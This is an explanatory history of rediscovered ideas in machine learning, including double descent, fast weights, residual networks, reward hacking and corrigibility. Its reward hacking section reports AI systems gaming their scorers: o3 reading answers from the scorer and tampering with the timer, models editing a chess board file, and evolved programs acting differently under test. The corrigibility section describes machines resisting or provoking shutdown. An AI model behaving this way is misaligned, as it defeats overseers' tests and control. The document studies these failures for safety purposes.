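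Neural networks are a bigger problem for the claim that the phenomena are the same. A linear model has one parameter per input feature, so the early results couldn't show whether the number of parameters or the number of inputs determines where the peak falls. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) separates the two by showing that, in networks with nonlinear units, one peak appears when the number of training examples is close to the number of trainable parameters, and a second can appear when it matches the number of inputs. The parameter count is also only a rough guide to a peak's location. In *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025), the error of a physical learning system with 32 parameters peaked at five training examples, and the researchers suggest that the system may behave as if it had only two or three parameters.

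Loog and colleagues concede that Belkin's findings go "significantly" further than the old ones, because they include two-layer neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees). Belkin's group answered in *Reply to Loog et al.: Looking beyond the peaking phenomenon* (2020). The pattern was a new finding for neural networks. For linear models it looks like a rediscovery, though the main evidence that Belkin's group did not know of the early work is the claim that others had overlooked the pattern.

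Other people had lost track of the early work too. *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, a post on a forum for alignment researchers, says that Belkin and colleagues "first discovered" the phenomenon. The change of name probably contributed, since the older literature mostly says "peaking". Another likely reason is that the peak was easy to avoid, so people had little reason to study what happened beyond it. Vallet had already shown that regularization, which usually means penalizing large weights, helps. Support vector machines, a type of classifier, showed no peak in Duin's experiments. *What causes the test error?* (2020), which lists several of the early papers, also cites a proof that the best choice of penalty can remove the peak from linear regression.

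### Linear attention and fast weights

A Transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). From each token it calculates three lists of numbers: a key *k*, a value *v* and a query *q*. To produce its output at token *t*, the attention step compares the current query with every key so far, and adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match:

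*o*ₜ = *v*₁(*k*₁ᵀ*q*ₜ) + *v*₂(*k*₂ᵀ*q*ₜ) + … + *v*ₜ(*k*ₜᵀ*q*ₜ)

Standard Transformers also apply a function called softmax, which turns the key–query products into positive weights that add up to one. Without softmax, a program can get the same output while storing only one matrix *S*, which starts at zero:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ

*o*ₜ = *S*ₜ*q*ₜ

After *t* steps, *S*ₜ is the sum of all the products *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ. Multiplying it by *q*ₜ gives a sum of terms (*v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ)*q*ₜ, each of which equals *v*ᵢ(*k*ᵢᵀ*q*ₜ), because moving the brackets in a matrix product doesn't change the result.

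Suppose the first key is (1, 2) with value 3, the second key is (0, 1) with value 5, and the query is (2, 1). The keys match the query with strengths 4 and 1, so attention gives 3 × 4 + 5 × 1 = 17. The matrix method stores 3 × (1, 2) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 11), and multiplying that by the query also gives 6 + 11 = 17. For a text of 10,000 tokens, attention makes about 50 million comparisons between keys and queries, while the matrix method updates one matrix 10,000 times.

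In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a system in which a "slow" neural network learns to change the weights of a "fast" one while it runs. In one version, the slow network turns each input *x*ₜ into two lists of numbers, *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ, and the fast network's weights *W* change as follows:

*W*ₜ = *f*(*W*ₜ₋₁ + *a*ₜ*b*ₜᵀ)

*y*ₜ = *W*ₜ*x*ₜ

These equations become those for attention without softmax if *f* leaves its input unchanged, *a* is the value, *b* is the key, and a separate query replaces *x*ₜ. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) sets out the correspondence.

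The equivalence is narrower than people sometimes claim. Softmax takes the exponential of each key–query product, and that exponential can't be split exactly into one finite list of numbers for the key times another for the query. The multiplications therefore can't be regrouped, and the program has to keep every key. In 2020 Katharopoulos and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that can be split this way. Schlag and colleagues match the resulting "linear Transformers" to the 1991 system "apart from normalisation", meaning the division that makes the weights add up to one. The 1991 work therefore contains the core of linear attention but not the 2017 Transformer, although Schmidhuber has called the 1991 system the first kind of Transformer. Andreas Maier, in *Five Months in Munich* (2026), also treats the 2017 paper as a separate contribution that combined attention with information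 about word position, a training recipe and calculations suited to the available hardware.

No evidence shows whether the people who developed linear attention had the old reports in mind. Ba and colleagues had already published a connection between attention and a variant of fast weights in 2016, but differences in vocabulary made the connection harder to see. Transformer keys and values were called "self-invented activation patterns" in the fast-weight literature. Schlag and colleagues list hypernetworks, dynamic convolution and lambda networks among the newer names for related ideas.

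The 1991 system also had precedents. Karl Steinbuch described memories that store pairs of patterns as sums of such products in 1961, and Teuvo Kohonen published another in 1972 and John Hopfield in 1982. Schlag and colleagues point to a real difference, which is that those designers fixed in advance which patterns to store, while the 1991 network learned this by gradient descent. *Neural Differential Equations for Learning to Program Neural Nets* (2022) notes that the equivalence follows from an already known duality, by which a program can either store its examples and compare each new input with them or combine them all into one set of weights.

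Recognising the equivalence let researchers apply what they knew about one system to the other. A matrix memory whose keys have 64 numbers can hold at most 64 pairs without interference, since no more than 64 keys can be at right angles to one another. A linear Transformer has the same limit, which a long text may exceed. It also can't correct an entry. If a program stores 3 under the key (1, 0) and later stores 5 under the same key, the memory adds them and returns 8. Schlag and colleagues fixed this with a version of Widrow and Hoff's 1960 learning rule, which Rumelhart later extended to several layers. The program looks up the key's current value (3) and adds some or all of the difference between it and the new value (2). If it adds the full difference, the memory returns 5. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) calls the resulting model the Delta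 Net.

### Highway networks and residual networks

In 2015 researchers could train networks with a few dozen layers, but adding more often made them worse, even on their own training data. Two teams got around this by letting a layer's input skip past the layer. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, published in May, give each layer this form:

*y* = *H*(*x*)·*T*(*x*) + *x*·*C*(*x*)

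Here *H* is the layer's ordinary calculation. *T* and *C* are gates, learned functions of the input that determine how much of the transformed signal and how much of the original signal get through. In December, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, used a simpler form:

*y* = *F*(*x*) + *x*

The layer now only has to learn *F*, the change to make to its input, which is called the residual.

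Schmidhuber's side treats the second equation as the first with both gates fixed at 1. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016), from the highway team, describes residual networks this way. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), from researchers outside that team, also calls them a special case of highway networks.

This is correct for the general equation, but the networks that Srivastava and colleagues trained had *C* = 1 − *T*, so the gates couldn't both be 1. The closest match to a residual connection is to set each gate to a half, which gives *y* = ½(*H*(*x*) + *x*). The paper on ensembles calls the two architectures equivalent at this setting. Maier overlooks the constraint when he writes that driving the gates towards 1 produces exactly the residual connection.

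The factor of a half compounds with depth. In a stack of plain residual layers, the final output is the original input plus everything the layers added, so the training signal can travel back to every layer directly at full strength. If each of 54 shortcuts halves the signal, less than a trillionth of it gets through by the direct route. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, using 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. The plain shortcut gave a test error of 6.61%, and fixed gates of a half gave 12.35%. Learned gates in the highway style reached 8.70% at best, and failed to train properly from many starting values.

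Kaiming He's team came much closer to the plain shortcut's result, with a test error of 6.91%, by gating only the shortcut and starting that gate almost fully open. This network could in principle learn to copy the plain shortcut, but its training error was still higher than with the plain shortcut. The team concluded that gates make a network harder to train, even when they don't limit what it can represent.

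In 2025 Srivastava argued in *Weighted Skip Connections are Not Harmful for Deep Nets* that design mistakes in those experiments led to wrong conclusions about gates, and he published code for repeating the 110-layer comparison. If Srivastava is right, Kaiming He's team loses its best experimental reason for treating the two designs as different, but the constraint on the gates in the original highway networks remains a difference between them.

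The other dispute is over the word "concurrent", which He and colleagues use for highway networks. Seven months is short enough for the work to have overlapped. But their paper cites one of the highway papers as an earlier report of the problem they set out to solve, so they knew of the work before they published. That doesn't show that they got the shortcut from it, and *Development of Skip Connection in Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2024) points out that their stated motivation was different. The highway team borrowed gates from LSTM, an earlier network for sequences that Schmidhuber had developed with Sepp Hochreiter. He's team reasoned that a deeper network should never do worse than a shallow one, because its extra layers could copy their input, so they made copying easy.

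Residual networks clearly added something to the earlier work. Srivastava and colleagues had trained networks of up to 100 layers on handwritten digits and begun a trial with 900, but their deepest network with a published test accuracy had 32 layers. It scored 90.34% on CIFAR-10, against 92.24% for a 19-layer network, although it was also smaller and trained on fewer examples. Kaiming He and colleagues showed that residual networks became more accurate with depth on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Going from 18 to 34 layers raised an ordinary network's error from 27.94% to 28.54%, but cut a residual network's error from 27.88% to 25.03%. A group of their networks, up to 152 layers deep, won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest.

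It is therefore fair to call the residual network a simplified form of the highway network, but not the same network. Later work gives some support to both teams. *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning* (2026) reports that nearly all large modern models use the plain residual form, but also that very deep networks need some kind of shortcut, not necessarily the plain one. Learned shortcuts have also returned. In *LAuReL*, Menghani, Kumar and Kumar (2025) outperformed the plain connection with a learned generalization of it. The primer *skip connections* describes another recent design in which learned mixing of the shortcut signals made training unstable until researchers constrained it, roughly as He's team would have expected.

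### Schmidhuber's longer histories

Schmidhuber has argued about precedents like these for more than a decade. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) surveyed the field in 88 pages with 888 references. *Deep Learning: Our Miraculous Year 1990–1991* (Schmidhuber, 2019) traced many of the ideas behind modern AI to his own group in Munich, and *Who invented deep residual learning?* (Schmidhuber, 2025) gave a timeline for that idea. The broadest claim is in *Munich 1991* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2026), where David Ha of Sakana AI writes that "virtually every core building block" of today's systems dates from a few months of that year.

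Besides fast weights, the main items Maier lists include an April 1991 report on training a network without labels before its main task and on compressing one network into another, which is now called distillation. In June, Hochreiter's thesis explained why the training signal fades in deep networks and proposed connections with a fixed weight of 1 to preserve it. An August paper set two networks against each other, one generating outputs and the other trained to predict their consequences. Generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, also use two opposing networks, but the second is trained to tell generated examples from real ones.

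The histories are very useful for finding these dated documents. Maier thinks the field should cite them, but he credits later researchers with making the ideas work at scale. That is compatible with Schmidhuber's own rule, from his 2015 *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it and the popularizer for popularizing it.

Most of the disagreement is about how broadly to describe the invention, which the rule doesn't specify. The 1991 paper has priority if the invention is "two networks in competition", but not if it is the particular contest that researchers trained from 2014 on. The Munich group also loses credit under broad descriptions. If fast weights are described as "storing pairs of patterns in a matrix", Steinbuch invented them in 1961. If highway networks are described as "letting a signal skip some layers",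 the credit goes to the people who, as He and colleagues note, connected the inputs of early multilayer networks directly to the outputs.

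## Reward hacking, observed and named in several fields

Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in ways that defeat its purpose. The term spread through AI research after 2016, but a mathematician described the danger in 1960, social scientists described versions of it in the 1970s, and programmers repeatedly encountered it from the 1980s on. Whether they all found the same thing depends on how broadly one describes the problem, as with the Munich papers of 1991.

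### Wiener and the literal-minded machine

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, began with checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He thought it quite likely that somebody would use a similar learning machine to decide when to launch weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival. His other example was a bottle factory programmed to maximize output. Its owner might go bankrupt, surrounded by unsellable bottles, before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier.

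Wiener did not present the basic idea as new. He compared such machines to the magic in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the *Arabian Nights* and W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery. He added the argument that learning machines would follow instructions just as literally, and so fast that their owners might not know when to switch them off. He had no example of a machine that had behaved this way.

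Some of the people who later worried about AI seem to have reached Wiener's themes independently. A contributor to LessWrong, a forum with many discussions of AI risk, was "struck by the strong overlap" between those discussions and Wiener's article (*Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*). This surprise suggests that the forum's members did not usually cite Wiener, though his ideas could have reached them through other writers.

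### Three papers about people

"On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", published by the management scholar Steven Kerr in 1975, gives the example of universities, which hope that professors will teach well but promote them for their research. In the same year the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers try to use it for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, argued in the 1970s that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it. He cited a scheme in Texarkana in which contractors who were paid according to schoolchildren's test scores taught the children the answers to the test.

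These claims differ more than their usual summary, "be careful what you measure", implies. Kerr mainly blamed whoever set the reward, since the professors were responding to it sensibly. Campbell's contractors cheated, but Goodhart's regularity can collapse without cheating, because banks and firms change their behaviour when policy changes and the old statistics no longer describe them.

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied to Kerr that many of these organisations are not being foolish. Modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a reasonable way to do it. Their objection also makes it harder to apply the concept of reward hacking to institutions, because saying that somebody defeated the purpose of a reward requires knowing what the purpose was, and a police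 department may have more than one.

Kerr, Goodhart and Campbell worked in different disciplines and published within a few years of one another, so they may well have reached their conclusions independently. But complaints about quotas and targets were common long before 1975, and any of the three could have got the idea from them.

### Eurisko and the evolved programs

In about 1983 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat reported a case of reward hacking in his program Eurisko. The program invented heuristics (rules of thumb) and gave each one a score, which rose when the heuristic contributed to something valuable. One new heuristic soon had almost the highest possible score. Lenat found that after other heuristics produced a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers.

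Researchers in evolutionary computation have reported many more cases. They use a fitness function to score candidate programs or designs, and the computer repeatedly copies the best ones with random changes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of the results. In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk, scoring them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. They evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, and some added a somersault to go further. Krcah, who built on Sims's work, wanted creatures that could jump, so he scored the maximum height of their centre of gravity. Some of the highest-scoring creatures were motionless towers. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and got creatures shaped like a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled head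 first and swung their foot into the air.

Several of the stories concern GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving patches. Researchers asked it to fix a sorting program and checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed the check because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a candidate's output matched the correct answers, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, perfect scores appeared because one candidate had deleted the files. With nothing left to compare against, the scoring program gave full marks to that candidate and the others.

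Some candidates exploited mistakes in a simulation instead. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier, and scored candidates lower the more stress they put on the aircraft and pilot. Candidates with near-perfect scores appeared almost immediately. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed to zero, so the simulation recorded no stress.

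Charles Ofria's self-copying programs evolved to behave differently when tested, which is a current worry about AI systems. Ofria wanted to stop the programs from getting faster at copying themselves, so he measured each new mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. The rates rose anyway. He had used the same inputs in every test, and programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when those inputs appeared. After he made the test inputs match the normal ones, programs evolved that performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking the copying rate along each line of descent and removing any program that outpaced its ancestors.

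The organisers used the field's mailing lists to ask for stories, received 90 and published 32, covering the work of more than 50 researchers. They say most such results had never been published, though some had, including the GenProg cases. Researchers usually regarded them as frustrating bugs, fixed them and told the stories at conferences for laughs. Because people volunteered the stories and the organisers picked the "greatest hits", nobody can use the collection to estimate how often such results occur. Lehman and colleagues do think a badly specified score is probably the most common way that digital evolution surprises people.

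People can rediscover the general finding that a search for high scores tends to turn up whatever the person who designed the score forgot to rule out. A single example, such as the falling creature, is not in itself a rediscovery. Most of these researchers fixed a particular bug and did not publish the general lesson, which some may have already heard from colleagues.

### The bicycle and the potential function

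Researchers in reinforcement learning, or trial-and-error training with a reward function, ran into the same problem when using a technique borrowed from animal training. The behavioural psychologist B. F. Skinner had taught animals complicated behaviour by rewarding simple steps towards it, a method called shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used shaping to teach a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. They reported that it "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters" around the starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

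Klassen's slides contain a version small enough to check by hand. Four positions lie in a row, with the goal after the fourth. Each move between positions earns −1, and reaching the goal from the fourth position earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forwards now earns −1 + 3 = 2, while a move back still earns −1. Going forwards and back therefore earns 1 in total. The program can repeat this forever, so a bicycle that keeps going back and forth eventually earns more than one that reaches the goal.

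Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from *s* to *s*′ is

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 by which the value of a reward shrinks with each step of delay. With no discounting (γ = 1) and potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions, a move forwards still earns 2, but a move back now earns −1 − 3 = −4. The round trip costs 2, exactly as it did before anyone added bonuses.

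The γ in the formula matters when there is discounting. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the bicycle goes from potential 0 to potential 3 and back:

- The bonus for the first move is 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7.
- The bonus for the second move is 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3. It comes one step later, so it counts as 0.9 × −3 = −2.7.

The bonuses cancel. Without γ in the formula, they would be 3 and −3, the second would be discounted to −2.7, and every loop would leave a net gain of 0.3.

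The same cancellation happens on any route. The discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. When γ is below 1 and the sum is infinite, only −Φ(*s*₀) is left, which depends only on where the bicycle starts. Every policy's total reward therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best and near-optimal ones stay near-optimal.

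Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus may make worse behavior look best, unless the designer can assume more about the environment. In a robot soccer example from Brown University lecture slides (2024), bonuses for getting the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring goals.

Ng and colleagues presented their theory partly as an explanation of some "well-known 'bugs'" in shaping. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2023), Porteus had established a similar result in 1975 under the name "transformation method", and Ng and colleagues re-established it and added the partial converse. The notes do not make clear whether Ng and colleagues had seen Porteus's work. If they had not, the main positive result on how to avoid one form of reward hacking is itself a rediscovery under a new name.

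Potential-based shaping guarantees that added bonuses do not change which policies are optimal, but it does not correct flaws in the original reward. It would have stopped the bicycle from circling, because the designers did want it to reach the goal, but it would not have helped with GenProg's sorting test, where the original score was the problem. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that lack this guarantee.

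### Unhackable proxies

Often the designer cannot write down the true reward and uses a stand-in, or proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a better score on the proxy could ever mean a worse result. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and *J*(π) is the total reward it earns on average. Skalse and colleagues call a true reward and a proxy hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

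*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

If there is no such pair, the two rewards are unhackable. One may rank two policies equal where the other does not.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to its owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the rewards are hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the rewards are unhackable, because any policy that scores higher on the proxy cleans at least one more of those rooms, which makes up for neglecting the kitchen.

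This works only because the robot cleans a room completely or not at all. If it can also act at random, one policy might clean the attic half the time and nothing else, while another cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, 0.5 to 0.4, but the owner prefers the second, 1.4 to 0.5. Once policies can differ by small amounts, a slight gain on the proxy can come with a large loss elsewhere.

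The main theorem generalizes this to environments with finitely many states, all reachable, and a finite number of actions, at least two. The policies choose actions based only on the current state, possibly at random, and the rewards depend only on the state and the action. The set of policies must contain an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy whose action probabilities can all shift slightly in any direction without leaving the set. Under these conditions, if two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant across the set, they rank all its policies in the same order. The stronger claim in the paper's abstract, that one of the two rewards must be constant, leaves out pairs with identical rankings.

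The proof relies on a policy's value, *J*(π), being a weighted sum. It adds up discounted counts of how often the policy takes each action in each state, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Each reward function therefore has a single direction in which changes to these visit counts raise the value fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, and any open set of policies contains two that differ by such a change. It does not help to consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only those that are almost deterministic, because both sets contain open sets.

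For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues state in their second theorem that any true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, as long as at least two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reports a missing condition, that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. The condition fails for any set of two policies, since two points always lie on a line. If the first policy has the higher true reward, a proxy that is not constant must either rank the two the same way, which makes it equivalent, or reverse them, which makes it hackable. The correction is minor and does not affect the main theorem.

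A potential-based bonus shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so it leaves their ranking unchanged. The shaped reward is therefore one of the few proxies that are safe by Skalse and colleagues' definition. They knew of the earlier work on reward shaping and describe unhackability as a looser version of the idea that two rewards are equivalent if they order policies in the same way. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022), which Skalse also co-wrote, extends Ng's result to the full set of changes that preserve the best policies.

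Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". Under it, a reward for washing dishes counts as a hackable proxy because it gives a household robot no credit for solving climate change, though nobody expects that to come up while the robot is learning to wash dishes. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition closer to what engineers worry about. It starts from a reference policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Under this looser definition, researchers can prove that some proxies are safe to optimise, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) contains such a proof for rewards repaired with feedback.

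### The name and the catalogues

"Reward hacking" became the usual term after Dario Amodei and colleagues made it one of five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Their example was a cleaning robot that earns a reward for each mess it cleans up and so makes more messes. They connected the problem to Goodhart's observation in economics, by then known as Goodhart's law. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) described a program that played a boat-racing game by circling to collect power-ups instead of racing, much as the bicycle had circled 18 years earlier. It is unknown whether anyone at OpenAI had the bicycle in mind.

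In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published a list of examples under another name, "specification gaming". The list included old cases, such as Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic, and was open to additions from others. Lehman and colleagues had released their own collection weeks earlier, citing Goodhart and Campbell and describing their cases as "misspecified fitness functions".

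A year later, Lehman (2019) introduced Amodei's term "reward hacking" to evolutionary computation in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, while noting that most people in that field already knew the phenomenon. Lehman was knowingly renaming a familiar idea, and credited both sides. The paper also usefully distinguishes reward hacking from side effects. A robot that breaks a vase on its way across the room has caused a side effect, because it still reaches its goal, while a robot that makes messes in order to clean them up has hacked its reward.

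The new vocabulary affects who gets credit for being first. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, the first peer-reviewed work to focus specifically on reward hacking was a paper by Pan and colleagues from the same year. Pan and colleagues built proxy rewards by hand and found hacking in five of nine settings. The claim is plausible for work that uses the term "reward hacking", but Ng and colleagues had already analysed one form of the problem in a 1999 paper at a major conference, and called it a bug in shaping.

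### Language models

In June 2025 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. In one test, researchers asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a program run faster. The model searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and interfered with the clock timing it. This is very close to what the evolved programs did, but METR saw an important difference. The program in the boat race had no concept of a race and no way of learning what its designers wanted. When METR's researchers asked o3 whether the user intended behaviour like this, it answered no.

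In the same year, Palisade Research had reasoning models play against a strong chess program, in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*. Some models altered the file that stored the board position. The researchers had asked the models to win but had not trained them on the game, so the loophole was in an instruction rather than in a training reward.

METR's comparison with the boat and Palisade's use of Krakovna's term show that both groups built on recent AI safety work. The models may have been exposed to that work too, since their training text probably includes accounts of reward hacking.

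### One discovery or several

| Step | Relation to earlier work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960 | Transmitted from folk tales, then applied to learning machines | He names the stories |
| Kerr, Goodhart and Campbell, 1970s | Unknown, plausibly independent | Different disciplines, close dates |
| Eurisko, about 1983 | Unknown | Lenat had to work out what his program was doing |
| Evolved programs, from 1994 | Unknown | Researchers passed the stories on by word of mouth |
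| Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998 | Shaping transmitted from psychology, unknown for its failure | They discuss the psychology |
| Ng and colleagues, 1999 | Transmitted from known bugs, unknown for Porteus's result | They set out to explain the bugs |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016, and Krakovna, 2018 | Transmitted | They use earlier ideas and cases |
| Lehman and colleagues, 2018 | Transmitted | They cite Goodhart and Campbell |
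| Skalse and colleagues, 2022 | Transmitted | They cite Goodhart, Krakovna and Ng |
| METR and Palisade, 2025 | Transmitted | They use the established examples and terms |

None of these steps is a proven independent discovery. The three papers of the 1970s are the best candidates, but the only evidence of their independence is that their authors were in different fields.

People who see these cases as a single discovery can point out that in each one, somebody wants one thing, measures another, and optimizes the measure until it no longer tracks what they want. This description is useful because it led Amodei and colleagues to economics, and it would have given Sims or Feldt good reason to inspect their highest-scoring results before trusting the scores.

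But it leaves out the cause, which varies. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant listed four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Selecting the highest score on a noisy measure partly selects for luck. A relationship that holds in ordinary cases can fail at extremes. Changing a measure doesn't advance the goal if the measure was only a symptom of it. And people with goals of their own may deliberately manipulate the measure. The Texarkana contractors are an example of the fourth mechanism. Feldt's aircraft fits the second, since the simulation worked until the forces became extreme.

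The remedies also differ, which is the stronger argument for treating these as separate findings. A potential function stops a bicycle from circling but would not help with a deleted file. Changing the test questions might have defeated the contractors, but the similar change Ofria made to his inputs only slowed his programs down. Kerr's universities could promote good teachers if they want good teaching.

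People have restated the same warning many times, but the explanations and cures are separate findings that share a label. Recent theory supports this. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* deals with programs that plan using a learned simulation of the world and find a policy that does better in the simulation but worse in reality, as Feldt's aircraft did. Researchers call this "model exploitation", and it resembles reward hacking with a faulty simulation in place of a faulty reward. Every case of it can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking, but the reverse is not true. On large sets of policies, both problems are almost impossible to avoid. On finite sets, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward do not guarantee an unexploitable simulation, so engineers cannot safely treat the two as the same problem.

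## Proposals for machines that accept correction

Designers who find that they have given a machine the wrong reward need to be able to stop it and change it. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown by its overseers without resisting or manipulating them. Researchers have published about ten proposals for achieving it since 2010, and many of them are similar. Because the field is small and its members mostly cite one another, these similarities usually come from researchers repeating ideas they know from earlier work rather than rediscovering them independently. The main possible exception is the assistance game.

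### Turning off the power

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but added that humans as a species would still feel humbled. In 1960, Norbert Wiener was less confident because he worried about how fast learning machines would act. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with Wiener's warning about using a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively".

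In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to preserve itself, because it can do little for the goal once somebody has switched it off. Stuart Russell's version, which Hudson (2026) quotes in *Corrigibility Transformation*, is "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument applies even to a machine that feels no fear, as long as it can predict how being switched off would affect its goal.

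### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of defection. A clever AI would take control of the detonator first. But if the AI valued being blown up as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to do so.

Suppose a machine expects to achieve 100 units of value if it keeps running and 10 if someone shuts it down. It would sacrifice up to 90 units to avoid an otherwise certain shutdown. If its designers add 90 units of compensation whenever it is shut down, both outcomes are worth 100. Using even one unit to disable the shutdown button would leave the machine with 99, so it has no motive to resist.

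Armstrong's general rule changes the value of every outcome in which the shutdown happens:

*v* = *u* − *U*(shutdown) + *U*(no shutdown)

Here *u* is the outcome's original value, and each *U* is the average original value of all outcomes of that kind that share the same history up to that moment. In the example, the rule subtracts 10 and adds 100. Armstrong proved that a machine that maximises *v* makes the same decisions beforehand no matter how likely the shutdown is.

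Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned the idea into a formal test. Armstrong was one of the co-authors, so there is no doubt about transmission here. They asked for a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number) that meets five conditions:

- The machine shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to cause the press.
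- Any machines it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

A fixed compensation fails this test. If shutdown is worth 10 and continuing is worth 100, the right compensation is 90. If a setback then cuts the value of continuing to 40, shutdown with compensation is still worth 100, so the machine gains 60 by getting itself shut down and might frighten its operators into pressing the button. If good luck instead raises the value of continuing to 150, the machine would sacrifice up to 50 to keep the button from being pressed. Soares and colleagues proved both results in general terms.

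Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, reproduced both failures in a simulated car factory. The machine can build ten petrol cars at each step and earns 2 for each, until people press a button to end petrol production. It can also give up one car to lobby for an earlier or later press. If an electric car earns 1 after the press, income falls from 20 a step to 10, so the machine lobbies for delay. If an electric car earns 2.5, the machine lobbies for an early press. If an electric car earns exactly 2, the machine doesn't lobby. Holtman credits Armstrong with the insight that nobody has to find this balance in advance, because the machine can calculate the compensation itself when the button is pressed.

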